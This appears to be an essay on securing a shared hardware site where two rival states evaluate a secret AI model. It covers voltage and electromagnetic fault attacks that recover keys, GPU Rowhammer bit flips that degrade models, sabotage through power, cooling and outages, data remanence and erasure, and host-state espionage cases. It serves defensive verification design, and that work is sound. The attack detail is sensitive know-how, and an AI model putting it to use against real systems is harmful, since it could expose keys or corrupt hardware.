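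A processor works in steps timed by a clock. At 2 gigahertz, each step lasts 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and signals inside the chip have to arrive before the step ends. Lowering the voltage slows the signals, so one that normally takes 450 picoseconds might take 520, and the chip then records the wrong value. Speeding up the clock causes the same error by shortening the step. Heat or a strong electromagnetic pulse can also cause errors.

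A single error can defeat a security check. When a chip starts up, it checks the signature on its software and stops if the signature is invalid. If an error reverses the result of the check, or makes the chip skip the instruction to stop, the chip runs software it should have rejected.

An error can also reveal a key. In RSA, a common signature method, the secret is a pair of prime numbers, and only their product is public. Many programs save time by calculating each signature in two halves, one for each prime. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so the public number is 77, and the correct signature for a message is 30. An error in the half that uses 11 might produce 16 instead. The two signatures differ by 14, and the largest number that divides both 14 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. Real primes have hundreds of digits, but a computer can still find the common divisor almost instantly.

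### What researchers have done, and the access they needed

Some attacks need only software, because many processors let privileged software adjust their voltage to save power. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Van Bulck and colleagues (2020) used this control to lower the voltage of Intel processors while an enclave was computing, and recovered encryption keys from the resulting errors. Memory encryption didn't help, because the errors arose inside the processor. Intel then issued updates that disable the control, and its attestation now shows whether the control is off.

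Other attacks require attaching wires to the motherboard, where a separate chip called a regulator supplies the processor's voltage. In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) connected a $30 circuit board to the link between the processor and the regulator and sent the regulator their own commands. They recovered enclave keys from fully updated Intel processors. Intel replied that opening the case was outside its threat model and made no further change.

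Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, used a similar method on the security processor inside AMD's EPYC server chips. They made the processor run their own software and extracted the keys behind its attestations. On the newest of the three generations they tested, preparation took under four hours, and automated attempts then succeeded after about 46 minutes on average. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

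Both motherboard attacks require an open case, which the guards should prevent. The site operator could attack without opening the case by using the management controller, a small computer on most server motherboards that lets staff restart or repair the machine from another room. On some boards, it can also send commands to the voltage regulator. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) used this connection to attack an enclave on an Intel server processor without touching the machine. They recovered a private key in 66 of 253 attempts over nine hours. They also destroyed two processors rated for at most 1.52 volts by raising the voltage to 2.84. On another manufacturer's board, they could cut the processor's power and keep it off until someone disconnected the machine by hand.

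Intel's attestation would not have revealed the attack, because it did not cover the management controller's software. Supermicro, which made the first board, had already prevented the attack in its next generation of boards, whose controllers accept only signed software and block direct commands to the regulator. A and B could choose boards with these protections, compare the controller's software with a copy that both have inspected, and unplug its network cable before the secrets arrive. With the cable unplugged, the operator would have to ask the guards to restart a machine.

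### Bit flips in accelerator memory

A program can also cause errors by reading the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight such flips in an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. A single flip in the most significant bit of a weight's exponent, which can turn 0.05 into about 3,277, lowered the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percent. The paper assumes that the attacker and the victim share the card and that its error correction is off. Nvidia recommends turning error correction on.

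That advice no longer protects the A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the card with error correction on, and each error stopped the card until someone reset it. Within 18 hours the card had enough errors to qualify for replacement as defective. The attack caused no bit flips on the newer cards tested, or on the A30, an older data center card with high-bandwidth memory. A and B's accelerators would use a later generation of that memory, so the A30 result is encouraging but doesn't rule out an attack on them.

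The site operator can't run programs on the accelerators, but A and B both supply code. A program that caused these errors could spoil the score. It could also make a card look broken, which could bring a technician into the room.

Nobody appears to have published a successful voltage or electromagnetic fault attack on a data center accelerator. The closest results from 2026 come from smaller hardware. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, removed the heat sinks from small Nvidia boards and used electromagnetic pulses to change a model's behavior without causing a crash. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, ran an RTX 3090, a gaming card, at its lowest stable voltage, about a fifth below normal. The arithmetic errors were so small that a trained model's accuracy barely changed.

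These last results suggest that a slightly low voltage would not change a score much. A model can tolerate small errors that would ruin a signature, so the host processor and its keys are probably the more attractive target.

### From the wall to the chip

Electricity goes through several stages before it reaches a processor. Power supplies on a shelf in the rack typically convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and regulators on the board reduce this to about 1 volt. Each stage stores some energy and corrects its own output. A typical server supply can keep running through an interruption of 10 to 20 milliseconds but shuts down if it lasts longer. A disturbance in the utility feed therefore usually either is absorbed before it reaches the processor or switches the machine off.

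Using the utility feed to cause an error at a chosen moment would also be very difficult. One cycle of 50-hertz mains lasts 20 milliseconds, during which a 2-gigahertz processor completes 40 million steps. *PMFault* worked without precise timing, but only because the researchers could set the voltage at the regulator.

| Where the operator acts | What it could probably do | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
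| Utility feed | Stop the machines; damage power supplies with a surge | A battery and surge protection inside the room |
| Coolant supply | Slow the machines, then stop them | A tank of coolant inside the room |
| Replaced power shelf | Stop or damage the machines; hide a recorder or transmitter; send commands over any management link | Extra power supplies from the start, and no replacements |
| Management port | Change a processor's voltage on a vulnerable board and recover keys | Unplugging it |

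A battery inside the room would have to hold about 86 megawatt-hours to run the rack for a month, thirty times as much as for a one-day test. The states could instead use two smaller batteries, charging one while the other ran the rack, so that the rack never connected directly to the grid.

Cooling is an even cruder tool. In a liquid-cooled rack, a closed loop carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger, where the building's water takes it away. If the operator shut off that water, 120 kilowatts of heat would warm a 200-liter loop by one degree every 7 seconds, or 30 degrees in three and a half minutes. The accelerators would slow down and then switch off. Heat might cause a few errors first, but the operator could hardly choose which ones. With 10,000 liters in the loop, the same rise would take nearly three hours, enough time to save the work and shut down properly.

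Cooling seldom fails by accident in a well-run data center. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a training job at Meta and attributes only two to system cooling and 155 to the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory. A cooling failure during A and B's test would therefore be more suspicious than a memory failure, although a small site might have less backup equipment than Meta.

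### How often something will break

Maintenance gives the operator its best chance to tamper with the hardware, because a technician has a legitimate reason to open a case. A one-day test would seldom need a technician. But A and B might want a month for long hacking exercises or repeated runs, and accelerators fail often enough that some could need repair in that time.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators that had 17 failures in 55 days. For a rack of 72 over 30 days, the same rate gives:

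17 ÷ (504 × 55) × 72 × 30 ≈ 1.3 failures

Meta's experience gives similar numbers. The first row below assumes eight accelerators per server.

| Cluster | Reported rate | Expected failures in A and B's rack in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 accelerators | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 0.6 |
| Meta's Llama 3 training, 16,384 accelerators | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 1.0 |
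| Lablup, 504 accelerators | 17 failures in 55 days | 1.3 |
| Meta, 100,000 accelerators | One failure every 18 minutes | 1.7 |

Many of these failures need no new part. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, reports that restarting on the same hardware solved 22.7 percent of such failures at ByteDance. In another study, of 256 accelerators, restarting the training processes solved 73 percent, and the rest needed a reset, a repair or a replacement. At these rates, between 0.4 and 1.0 of the 1.3 failures would need more than a restart. Some of those would need only a reset, so A and B should expect less than one swap in the month. The chance of at least one failure that a restart couldn't fix would still be roughly 30 to 64 percent.

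IBM's experience also suggests less than one swap. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 percent a month. If those rates are per server, nine servers would have between 0.2 and 0.45 failures a month, on average. The vendor had to repair many of IBM's failures, so A and B might have to admit a technician whose employer answers to one of the two governments.

None of these estimates covers every visit. If one of several power supplies breaks, the others keep the rack running and the failure may not count as an interruption, but the operator would still want to replace the broken one.

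### Repairing the rack or running on spares

The two states could let technicians make repairs while guards from both sides watch. They would first erase the secrets, then inspect the new part, close the case and reload everything. Or they could install spare servers at the start, check them along with the others, and repair nothing until the test is over.

| | Repair under joint escort | Running on spares |
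|---|---|---|
| Open cases during the test | Perhaps one in a month | None |
| New parts during the test | Each needs inspection | None |
| What an attacker gains by causing a failure | A visit to the rack | One fewer spare |
| Main cost | Delay, and engineers on call from both states | Extra servers, power and space |

Suppose the model needs nine servers, and each of the 1.3 failures expected in a month permanently disables one. With four spares, the states would have about a 1 percent chance of ending the month with fewer than nine working servers. They might not need any spares if the model fits on one server. A server with eight B200 accelerators has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Nine servers could then run nine copies, and each failure would slow the test by about a ninth of its original speed.

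Running on spares looks much safer than repairing broken servers, mainly because an attacker can cause a failure to prompt a repair. *PMFault* and *GPUThor* both describe ways to disable a machine through software. If a broken server stays switched off inside its sealed case, disabling it gains the attacker very little.

The states could set up most shared equipment so that nobody has to approach the servers when a part fails. They could install more power supplies than the rack needs and leave broken ones in place. Pumps and heat exchangers could stand outside the shielded room, where the operator could repair them. Network switches inside the rack would need duplicates. If a part without a duplicate failed, the states would have to erase the secrets and start a new test after the repair.

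### When an accident looks like sabotage

Hardware can produce wrong results without stopping. At Meta, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors or silently corrupted data. Salpekar and colleagues write that engineers traced them to seven servers, and that the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

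If that happened during the test, A's model might fail questions it would normally pass, and A would suspect B or the operator. Meta's engineers could examine any machine, but engineers from A and B could not freely examine one that held the other state's secrets, so they might never agree on the cause.

They could still agree on the score. The test program could run each question on two servers, with settings that make the answers repeatable, and use a third server if the answers differ. Salpekar and colleagues find faulty servers in a similar way, by repeating the same training run and comparing the results. The program could also recompute the hash of the weights from time to time, as Horvath and colleagues recommend. These checks would catch a natural fault or an attack on one server, but not a flaw that affected every server in the same way.

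The number of failures is weaker evidence of sabotage. At a rate of 1.3 a month, five or more would happen by chance in about one month in a hundred. But that assumes failures are independent, and bad servers tend to fail repeatedly. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a job. Five failures on one server probably mean the server is bad, while five on different servers would be harder to explain. A and B could run the rack with a public model for a month beforehand, remove the bad servers, and record how often the others fail.

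### Outages that stop an unwelcome test

An operator can stop a test without bypassing the chip's protection. NVIDIA acknowledges that its protection can't keep the machines running if the operator switches them off. A power cut at the right moment could look like an ordinary fault.

Outages could change the result if the states restarted the evaluation after each one. Suppose A's model passes one run in five by luck, and A can arrange an outage whenever a run is going badly. If the states allow up to four runs, A's chance of a pass rises from 20 to 59 percent.

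The program should therefore save every finished answer in encrypted form and continue from there when the power returns. An outage would then delay the test without giving A a new set of answers. A and B could each hold part of the decryption key, so neither could read the saved answers alone. The program should also hide the running score until the end, so that nobody can tell when an outage would help.

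Hiding the score doesn't help if A already expects its model to fail and would prefer no test. A could refuse to reload the weights after an outage, or persuade the operator to cause more outages. The states could agree beforehand on a second site, run by a different operator, and on how long to wait before continuing the test there. If the power failed there too, B would have good reason to doubt that either outage was an accident.

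## What happens to the hardware after the test

After the program releases its score, the rack still holds most of what the guards were protecting. A's weights are in the accelerators' memory, B's questions may be in files created by accident, and both states have keys in the machines. Each state now wants to end the other's access, but they will probably disagree about what to do with the hardware.

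### Where data can remain

NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists the parts in one tray of its GB300 system. The tray has four accelerators with 720 gigabytes of memory in total, 1 terabyte of main memory, a 2-terabyte boot drive, eight 4-terabyte data drives and several network cards. A rack of 72 accelerators needs 18 trays, so it has 162 solid-state drives, which can hold about 600 copies of A's trillion-weight model.

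| Place | What it may hold | After the power goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Weights, questions and answers, all unencrypted | Contents fade |
| Processor memory | Weights and questions on their way to the accelerators, encrypted by the enclave | Contents fade |
| Solid-state drives | Encrypted weights, saved answers, temporary files | Contents stay for months or years |
| Firmware storage | Altered code; a few hidden keys | Contents stay |
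| Network cards | Fragments of traffic; their own firmware | Some contents stay |
| Management controllers | Error reports, temperatures, restart times | Logs stay |
| Monitoring logs | Power readings, camera footage, alarms | Contents stay, often on other machines |

A and B could avoid much of the problem by ordering trays without data drives. The test program would still need a little storage for its encrypted answers, but the states could use a few drives for this and destroy them afterwards.

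### Clearing, purging and destroying

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2, 2025) is the usual American reference. It defines sanitization as making data infeasible to recover "for a given level of effort", and A and B have to assume the effort of a national laboratory. The July draft of the revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes three sanitization methods.

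| Method | How it works | Whom it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Software overwrites every location a user can reach, or resets the device | Someone using the ordinary interface |
| Purge | The device runs a special erase command, or deletes the key to its encrypted data | An advanced laboratory; the device may still be usable |
| Destroy | A furnace, acid or a machine breaks down the device itself | An advanced laboratory; nobody can use the device again |

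Clearing isn't enough for a solid-state drive, because the drive has spare space that the user can't address. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, the user can address only 900 of a drive's 1,024 gigabytes. The other 124 could hold an eighth of A's model, or many thousands of copies of B's thousand questions. Destruction also has to be thorough. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding for anything but the least sensitive data, and warn that a laboratory may still be able to read parts of a drive with a bullet hole through it.

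Cryptographic erasure is the fastest way to purge a drive. The drive encrypts everything it stores, and its owner erases only the key, typically in a fraction of a second. The encrypted data remains, so anyone who copied the key beforehand can read everything if they have the drive or a copy of its contents. A planted transmitter could have leaked the key weeks earlier without leaving a trace on the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard also rule out the method if someone may have stored sensitive data on the drive before turning on encryption. A and B should therefore erase the keys as soon as the test ends and then destroy the drives.

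For methods of removing data other than cryptographic erasure, NIST now refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, NSA specifications, or any standard their organization approves. China would be unlikely to trust the NSA's claims about what data the agency can't recover, so the two states would have to agree on a joint standard or apply the stricter of their two national ones.

### What laboratories have recovered

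Ordinary computer memory keeps its contents for a short time after losing power. In 2008 a team led by J. Alex Halderman at Princeton University found that modules at normal temperature lost their contents between about 2.5 and 35 seconds after a power cut. When the team chilled modules to about −50 °C with spray from cans of compressed air, fewer than 1 percent of the bits had changed after ten minutes, which is long enough to move a module to another computer and read it.

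Those modules were several generations older than anything in A and B's rack. The same attack on a current server would yield data that the enclave had encrypted. The accelerators' memory is unencrypted, but it is sealed inside the package, so a thief couldn't move it to another machine. The thief would have to chill the accelerator, restart it and get past its software checks before the contents faded. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on high-bandwidth memory, or measured how long that memory keeps its contents. Leaving the rack switched off at room temperature for a day, under guard, should be more than enough.

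Nvidia's accelerators also wipe memory while they are running. Gu and colleagues traced how this works in enclave mode. When a program frees memory, a security engine on the accelerator checks a signed command and writes zeros over the physical location, one piece at a time. This finding applies to recent accelerators, but A and B would have to trust that Nvidia's engine does what it reports.

Solid-state drives have a worse record. In 2011 Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the built-in erase commands of 12 drives by reading the memory chips directly. Eight drives reported that they supported the standard command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the team couldn't check it, and only four of the other seven erased reliably. One drive reported success even though all its data was intact. Manufacturers have had 15 years to improve, but the states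 can't assume that a drive's own report is true. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) proposes that flash memory count its 1s after a deletion and report a pass or a fail, since an erased cell reads as 1, but a chip built to deceive could fake that report too.

Long use can also leave a physical imprint. A transistor that holds the same value for a long time ages slightly, which changes how fast signals pass through it. Drewes (2023), in *Pentimento*, measured this aging in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange, by renting them in Amazon's cloud and programming a timing circuit into them. These measurements revealed data that a previous user had loaded and long since removed, provided that the attacker knew the layout of that user's design. The imprint fades once the circuit stops holding the value.

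An attacker can't program a timing circuit into an ordinary accelerator, so the experiment doesn't apply directly. It is more relevant to network and monitoring equipment, which often contains FPGAs. A key kept in the same register for a month would be the most likely to leave a trace, and the test program could prevent that by changing its keys every few hours.

### Making a machine show that it is empty

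A proof of secure erasure lets a checker confirm that a device's memory has been wiped without relying on the device's own report. In the simplest version, which *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) attributes to Perito and Tsudik, the checker sends the device enough random data to fill its memory and then asks for it back. If the device returns all the data, it had no room to keep anything else.

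Sending that much data takes time. Amodo has been trying out a faster version, and samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, estimates that filling a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. Amodo instead has the machine generate the filling itself, using a method from Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. For A and B it would work roughly like this:

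1. The states restart the rack with a minimal operating system and give every machine a new random number.
2. Each machine calculates a long series of values from that number and writes them over its memory. Each value depends on earlier ones, so there is no quick way to work out one from the middle.
3. Each state's checking computer asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.
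4. A machine that had kept a secret in one of those locations would have to recalculate the missing value. In Amodo's setup that takes at least 65,536 steps, and the processor can do only about 41,000 in a millisecond.

Earlier methods assumed that the machine had no contact with other computers, which could supply the answers. Bursuc and colleagues proved that their method works even if another computer helps, as long as the link between the two is slow enough. At the shared site, the next tray could help over a very fast link. The states would therefore have to fill every tray at the same time, or the secrets could be moved from one tray to another before each is wiped.

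The erasure method also affects how much memory is erased. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several methods and finds that one requiring less computation erases only a small part of the memory.

Time is another reason to leave the drives out. From measurements on Nvidia H200 hardware, samdorey estimates that a tray of the similar GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its drives. Including 15 terabytes of drives would take more than 24 hours, because the drive in the trial slowed to an average of 160 megabytes per second once its fast cache filled. At that speed, the 34 terabytes in a GB300 tray would take about two and a half days one drive at a time, or seven hours if all nine could run at once.

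The proof protects A's weights better than B's questions. Amodo expects that up to about a gigabyte will be impossible to wipe, because the operating system and drivers have to stay in memory. A gigabyte could hold only a thousandth of A's weights, but 2,000 copies of B's questions. Random checks also protect A better. If a machine held back 1 percent of its memory, 300 checks would expose it 95 percent of the time. If a machine with a terabyte of memory held back only B's questions, B would need about six million checks for the same confidence, which would take an hour and 40 minutes at a millisecond each.

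The proof also covers only the memory that the states know about. It would not detect data on a planted chip with its own storage or in the spare space of a solid-state drive. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches.

### Destroying, storing or reusing the rack

Since no wipe is certain to be complete, A would want the machines destroyed. B has a reason to keep them, because a hidden circuit can take months to find and B might not learn until the following year that a supplier had been compromised. If the accelerators had been destroyed by then, B could never establish whether the score was genuine. But B's questions were on the same machines, so B would want the machines kept only if A couldn't access them alone.

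Companies face a milder form of this problem when a part fails under warranty. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020) offered customers of one of its systems the right to keep defective parts that might still hold sensitive data, instead of returning them as normally required.

The costs below are rough estimates that assume a rack of 72 recent accelerators costs about $4 million. Keeping two guards from each state on duty around the clock takes about 20 people, who might cost $150,000 each per year.

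| Option | What A gets | What B gets | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint destruction | Nothing left to read | Its questions are gone too, but so is the evidence | $4 million per test |
| Sealed storage | A veto over anyone opening the machines | A chance to examine them later, with A present | $3 million a year with constant guards; much less in a vault with two locks |
| Reuse for the same pair | No third party ever gets the machines | Hardware it can inspect between tests | $400,000 per test over ten tests, plus guards in between |

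If the states reuse the hardware to save money, one implant that the inspectors missed could compromise all ten tests. Reuse also gives an attacker years to prepare for a machine whose details are known. Storing the machines under constant guard costs nearly as much per year as a new rack, and A would still worry about what a laboratory might recover from them in ten years.

Joint destruction is probably the best choice for a secret frontier model, whose training may have cost hundreds of times as much as the rack. B can recover much of what it loses through destruction. Before the wiped machines go into the furnace, engineers from both states could open them together, X-ray the boards and compare the firmware with the hashes they recorded on delivery. They could also put unused accelerators from the same batch into sealed storage. Examining these later would reveal a flaw that the factory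 had put in every chip, but not one added to a single machine. For less sensitive models, it would make more sense for the same two states to reuse the hardware.

Whichever they choose, A and B should revoke the certificates that authenticate the rack's processors before any processor leaves the room, so that a key extracted later would be useless.

### Wiping in an emergency

Harack and colleagues suggest that each state might reserve the right to wipe, or even destroy, every device at the site that can hold data if the building is physically attacked. Neither state would need the other's consent, and an attack could include a seizure by the host.

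The states can wipe the hardware very quickly if they prepare for it. An H200 can write to its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so overwriting all 141 gigabytes would take about 0.03 seconds at full speed. Overwriting the drives would take hours, so they should hold only encrypted data, with the keys in memory that loses its contents without power. If an attacker cut the power first, the overwriting would stop, but the data in memory would start to fade. A small battery inside the shield could power the rest of the overwrite.

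A fast automatic wipe makes accidental wipes more likely, because nobody has time to check whether an alarm is real. Suppose each of the rack's 18 trays has a tamper sensor that gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days on average, and any alarm wipes the whole rack. The chance of an accidental wipe would be about 2 percent in a one-day test and about 42 percent in a one-month test.

Frequent false alarms would also make it easier for A to escape a bad result by faking one. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A's model is dangerous, and that if it is, A would fake an alarm in half of the tests not interrupted by a real accident. After a wipe during a one-day test, B should raise its estimate to about 88 percent. After a wipe during the one-month test, B should raise it only to about 30 percent, because accidents would explain most wipes. Requiring two different sensors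 to agree would make accidental wipes rarer and a convenient alarm harder for A to blame on an accident. Any button that guards can press should mechanically record which state's guard pressed it.

The right to destroy the hardware is much harder to justify than the right to wipe it. Both states have copies of their secrets at home, so with a wipe they lose only the unfinished test. With destruction they also lose the rack and any evidence in it. A state that had planted a circuit could destroy the rack just as the other side's inspectors were getting close to finding it, whereas a wipe would leave the circuit in place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an intermediate measure, an enclosure that permanently disables an accelerator when it detects tampering. That would keep a thief from using the chip while leaving it for inspectors to examine, but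 a false alarm could still ruin a $4 million rack.

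## Whether a neutral host state stays neutral

A and B can agree on who enters the rack room, but the host state controls the surrounding land and has its own police, power grid, border and intelligence service. The site may give the host little leverage, except, according to Harack and colleagues, through the information inside it. A copy of A's model weights would be very valuable to a country with no frontier model of its own.

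### What the host could do

The host's crudest option is to seize the site by force. Harack and colleagues write that every verification scheme has to assume the host might do this, even if it seems unlikely. But A and B would know almost at once, and their guards could probably wipe the machines before the host's soldiers reached them. In that case the host would gain only the hardware, and it would have angered two great powers.

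A host can also stop a test without entering the building. It could refuse a visa to one of B's guards, hold a part at customs, or cut the power on the pretext of urgent repairs. If the rack must stay locked whenever one state's guards are missing, a few visa refusals could stop the test. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the United Nations in New York, so the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

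The host could spy for itself by putting receivers in the building next door, tapping the site's phone lines or searching the guards' hotel rooms. A shield and an air gap would block some of this, but they wouldn't stop the host from searching the rooms.

The most serious danger is probably that the host secretly helps one rival, because that would undo joint custody. Suppose the host buys its weapons from A. A could ask for an hour in the plant room, or ask the police to detain B's guards over a traffic accident. The host might agree even if it wanted neither secret for itself.

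### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Embassies have the best-known legal protection against a host. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 bars the host's officials from entering an embassy without the consent of its head, and requires the host to protect the building. International organizations usually get similar promises in an agreement with the country where they are based. Breaking these promises can damage a host's relations with other states, but the promises don't physically prevent entry. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested a former vice president of Ecuador. Mexico broke off diplomatic relations, but Ecuador kept him in custody.

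It is less clear that this protection covers servers. Estonia wanted to keep government data abroad but did not want to be the first to test the question in court, so it negotiated a separate treaty with Luxembourg, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. The treaty text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017). People call the result a data embassy, though Luxembourg's government says in its explanation of the treaty that it is not legally an embassy. Monaco opened one in Luxembourg in 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

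According to OECD OPSI, Estonia owns the equipment and Luxembourg houses it in a data center that the Luxembourg government owns. Luxembourg is therefore both host state and landlord. The table compares what Estonia got with what A and B would need.

| What a host could do | What the agreement gives Estonia | What A and B would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the machines | Immunity from every legal process, including search and requisition | A way to wipe them before anyone reaches them |
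| Send officials inside | A right to refuse, except in a fire or similar emergency | A rule for emergencies |
| Keep people out | Access for Estonia's authorized representative | Guaranteed visas, and immunity for the guards |
| Cut power or communications | A room in full working condition; the same priority as embassies if communications fail | Their own battery |
| Read the traffic | A right to use encryption and couriers; no censorship | A shield against other signals |
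| End the arrangement | 24 months' notice; equipment returned only to Estonia | A second site |

The agreement gives no immunity to people. Estonia can manage without it because its servers mostly run unattended, but A and B's rack depends on guards whom the host's police could arrest.

The emergency clause would also be dangerous for A and B. In a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action, the agreement presumes Estonia's consent to entry. A firefighter could bring in a hidden interposer. A and B could install automatic fire suppression, train their own guards to use it, and require the guards to wipe the rack before anyone from the host enters. A false fire alarm would then ruin a test but not expose the weights.

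A treaty for the test site would cover two tenant states that distrust each other, so both would have to approve every visit by the host's officials. If one state's representative could consent alone, A could let the officials in while B objected. Luxembourg promised Estonia physical security that meets NATO standards. That reassures Estonia because both countries belong to NATO, but it would do little to reassure China.

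If Estonia and Luxembourg disagree, three arbitrators make a binding decision. Each country has two months to appoint one. If any arbitrators are still missing after three months, either country can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint them. This is too slow for a one-month test. The arbitrators could find that the host had broken its commitments, but by then A and B would have had to move or abandon the test.

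### What the Swiss authorities knew about Crypto AG

Switzerland belongs to no military alliance, and its companies benefit abroad from its neutral image. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments around the world. American intelligence worked with its Swedish owner from the 1950s, and in 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the company. Crypto AG exported some machines with strong encryption and others with encryption weak enough for these services to break. The German service left the partnership at the end of 1993.

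After journalists exposed the operation in February 2020, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, investigated. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known who owned Crypto AG since autumn 1993. The service let the operation continue and collected technical details of the weak machines so that it could read the messages too.

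In 1994 and 1995 the Swiss federal police investigated who owned Crypto AG. The intelligence service told them it had no evidence that foreign services were behind the company, and the police closed their inquiry without an answer. The committee concluded that the service had put its own intelligence gathering and its good relations with the Americans ahead of law enforcement. Later the Americans agreed to share the technical details, so the committee treated the arrangement as cooperation between the two services. It held the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what Crypto AG did.

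Only the head of the service and one or two others knew at any one time. No defense minister learned of the operation until August 2019, almost 26 years after the service did. In 2017 the head of the successor agency refused to accept a written note about it. The committee had asked about cryptology in 2007 and 2009, but officials did not mention the company.

A minister could sign a host agreement in good faith while the host country's intelligence service was helping state A, one of the two rivals. State B could question the whole cabinet without discovering this, because the cabinet wouldn't know.

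Experts disagree about whether Switzerland broke its neutrality. Swissinfo quotes Oliver Diggelmann, an international lawyer who considers it a clear violation, and Laurent Goetschel, a political scientist who thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew. They knew by 1993 at the latest, so by Goetschel's test it matters from then on. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Bundesrat, Switzerland's government, replied that it saw no breach of the 1907 Hague convention on neutrality and reported hardly any reaction from other states. Swiss law still allows the intelligence service and a foreign partner to jointly use a Swiss company to spy on other countries.

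The scandal also showed how a host can immobilize equipment by ordinary legal means. In December 2019 the Swiss authorities withdrew the general export licenses of two companies that had taken over parts of Crypto AG's business. Police later seized almost 400 of their devices. Prosecutors dropped the case a year after the withdrawal, and the companies then got new licenses. The committee thought the suspension had no legal justification, while the government defended it. A test site could lose a year in a similar dispute even if the host did not want to help either rival.

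### Spyware at the Iran talks

A host can also stay neutral and still fail to keep spies out. In June 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that it had found an advanced spying program, Duqu 2.0, on its own network. Kaspersky's *Duqu is back* linked some other infections from 2014 and 2015 to venues for the talks between Iran and six world powers on Iran's nuclear program. The Jordan Times' *Cyberattack targeted Iran nuclear talks venues* (2015) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the program was widely believed to belong to Israeli spies.

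Switzerland and Austria, both neutral, had hosted rounds of the talks. Swiss prosecutors opened an inquiry in May 2015 after a report from Swiss intelligence. The Local reported that they raided a site six days later and seized computer equipment. It also reported an Austrian inquiry into the Palais Coburg hotel in Vienna. Swissinfo's *Swiss halt inquiry into political espionage case* reports that investigators found spyware on many computers, including servers, at the Hotel President Wilson in Geneva. Swiss prosecutors suspended their inquiry after 18 months. According to Federal Times, they had evidence of a crime but could not identify who had committed it.

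Although an isolated rack is a much harder target than a hotel network, the test site's operator would also have ordinary computers for door passes, cameras, cooling and deliveries. A spy who controlled them might learn when the weights would arrive and which guards would be on duty. A and B would want the host's intelligence service to look for such intrusions, as the Swiss service did in Geneva. To do this, the service would need access to the operator's network, and that access would also help it spy on the site.

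### The embassy that became a listening device

The construction of a new US embassy in Moscow shows what local builders can hide, although the Soviet Union was not a neutral host. It began in 1979 with Soviet workers and materials. The workers put listening devices in the concrete, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*. They also added loose diodes, wrenches and pipes so that electronic scanners and metal detectors would find suspicious objects everywhere.

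Robert Lamb, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the United States had known about bugging in its new Moscow embassy building since 1979 and had a plan for finding the devices, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. The plan fell short because the Soviets had used the structure itself as a listening device. Work stopped only in 1985, when the building was about 65 percent complete. The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel* reported that experts expected to need two to five years to find out whether they could neutralize the bugs. In December 1989 the White House decided to tear the building down and start again, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, gave the American ambassador the plans for the bugging. The building opened in 2000.

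Inspection visits during construction would be a weak safeguard at the test site. At the US embassy in Moscow, American supervisors worked alongside the Soviet builders and knew about the bugs, but the United States still ended up with a building it couldn't use. The advice was to rebuild with American workers and materials. The two rival states can't simply copy this, because each would also distrust the other's builders.

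The two states could let a local company build a bare hall, then assemble a metal room inside it from parts they had both inspected. If the room stood on legs and clear of the walls, inspectors could examine all six sides. As with the accelerators, the states could order spare panels, pick some at random to use, and cut up the rest to inspect them. Any bugs in the hall's concrete would then be outside the shielded room, though they might still pick up guards' conversations or signals from the power cables.

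### How well the safeguards would work

Having sites in more than one country should protect well against a host acting alone, as the United Nations found when it moved meetings to Geneva. It would protect less well if A could put pressure on every host.

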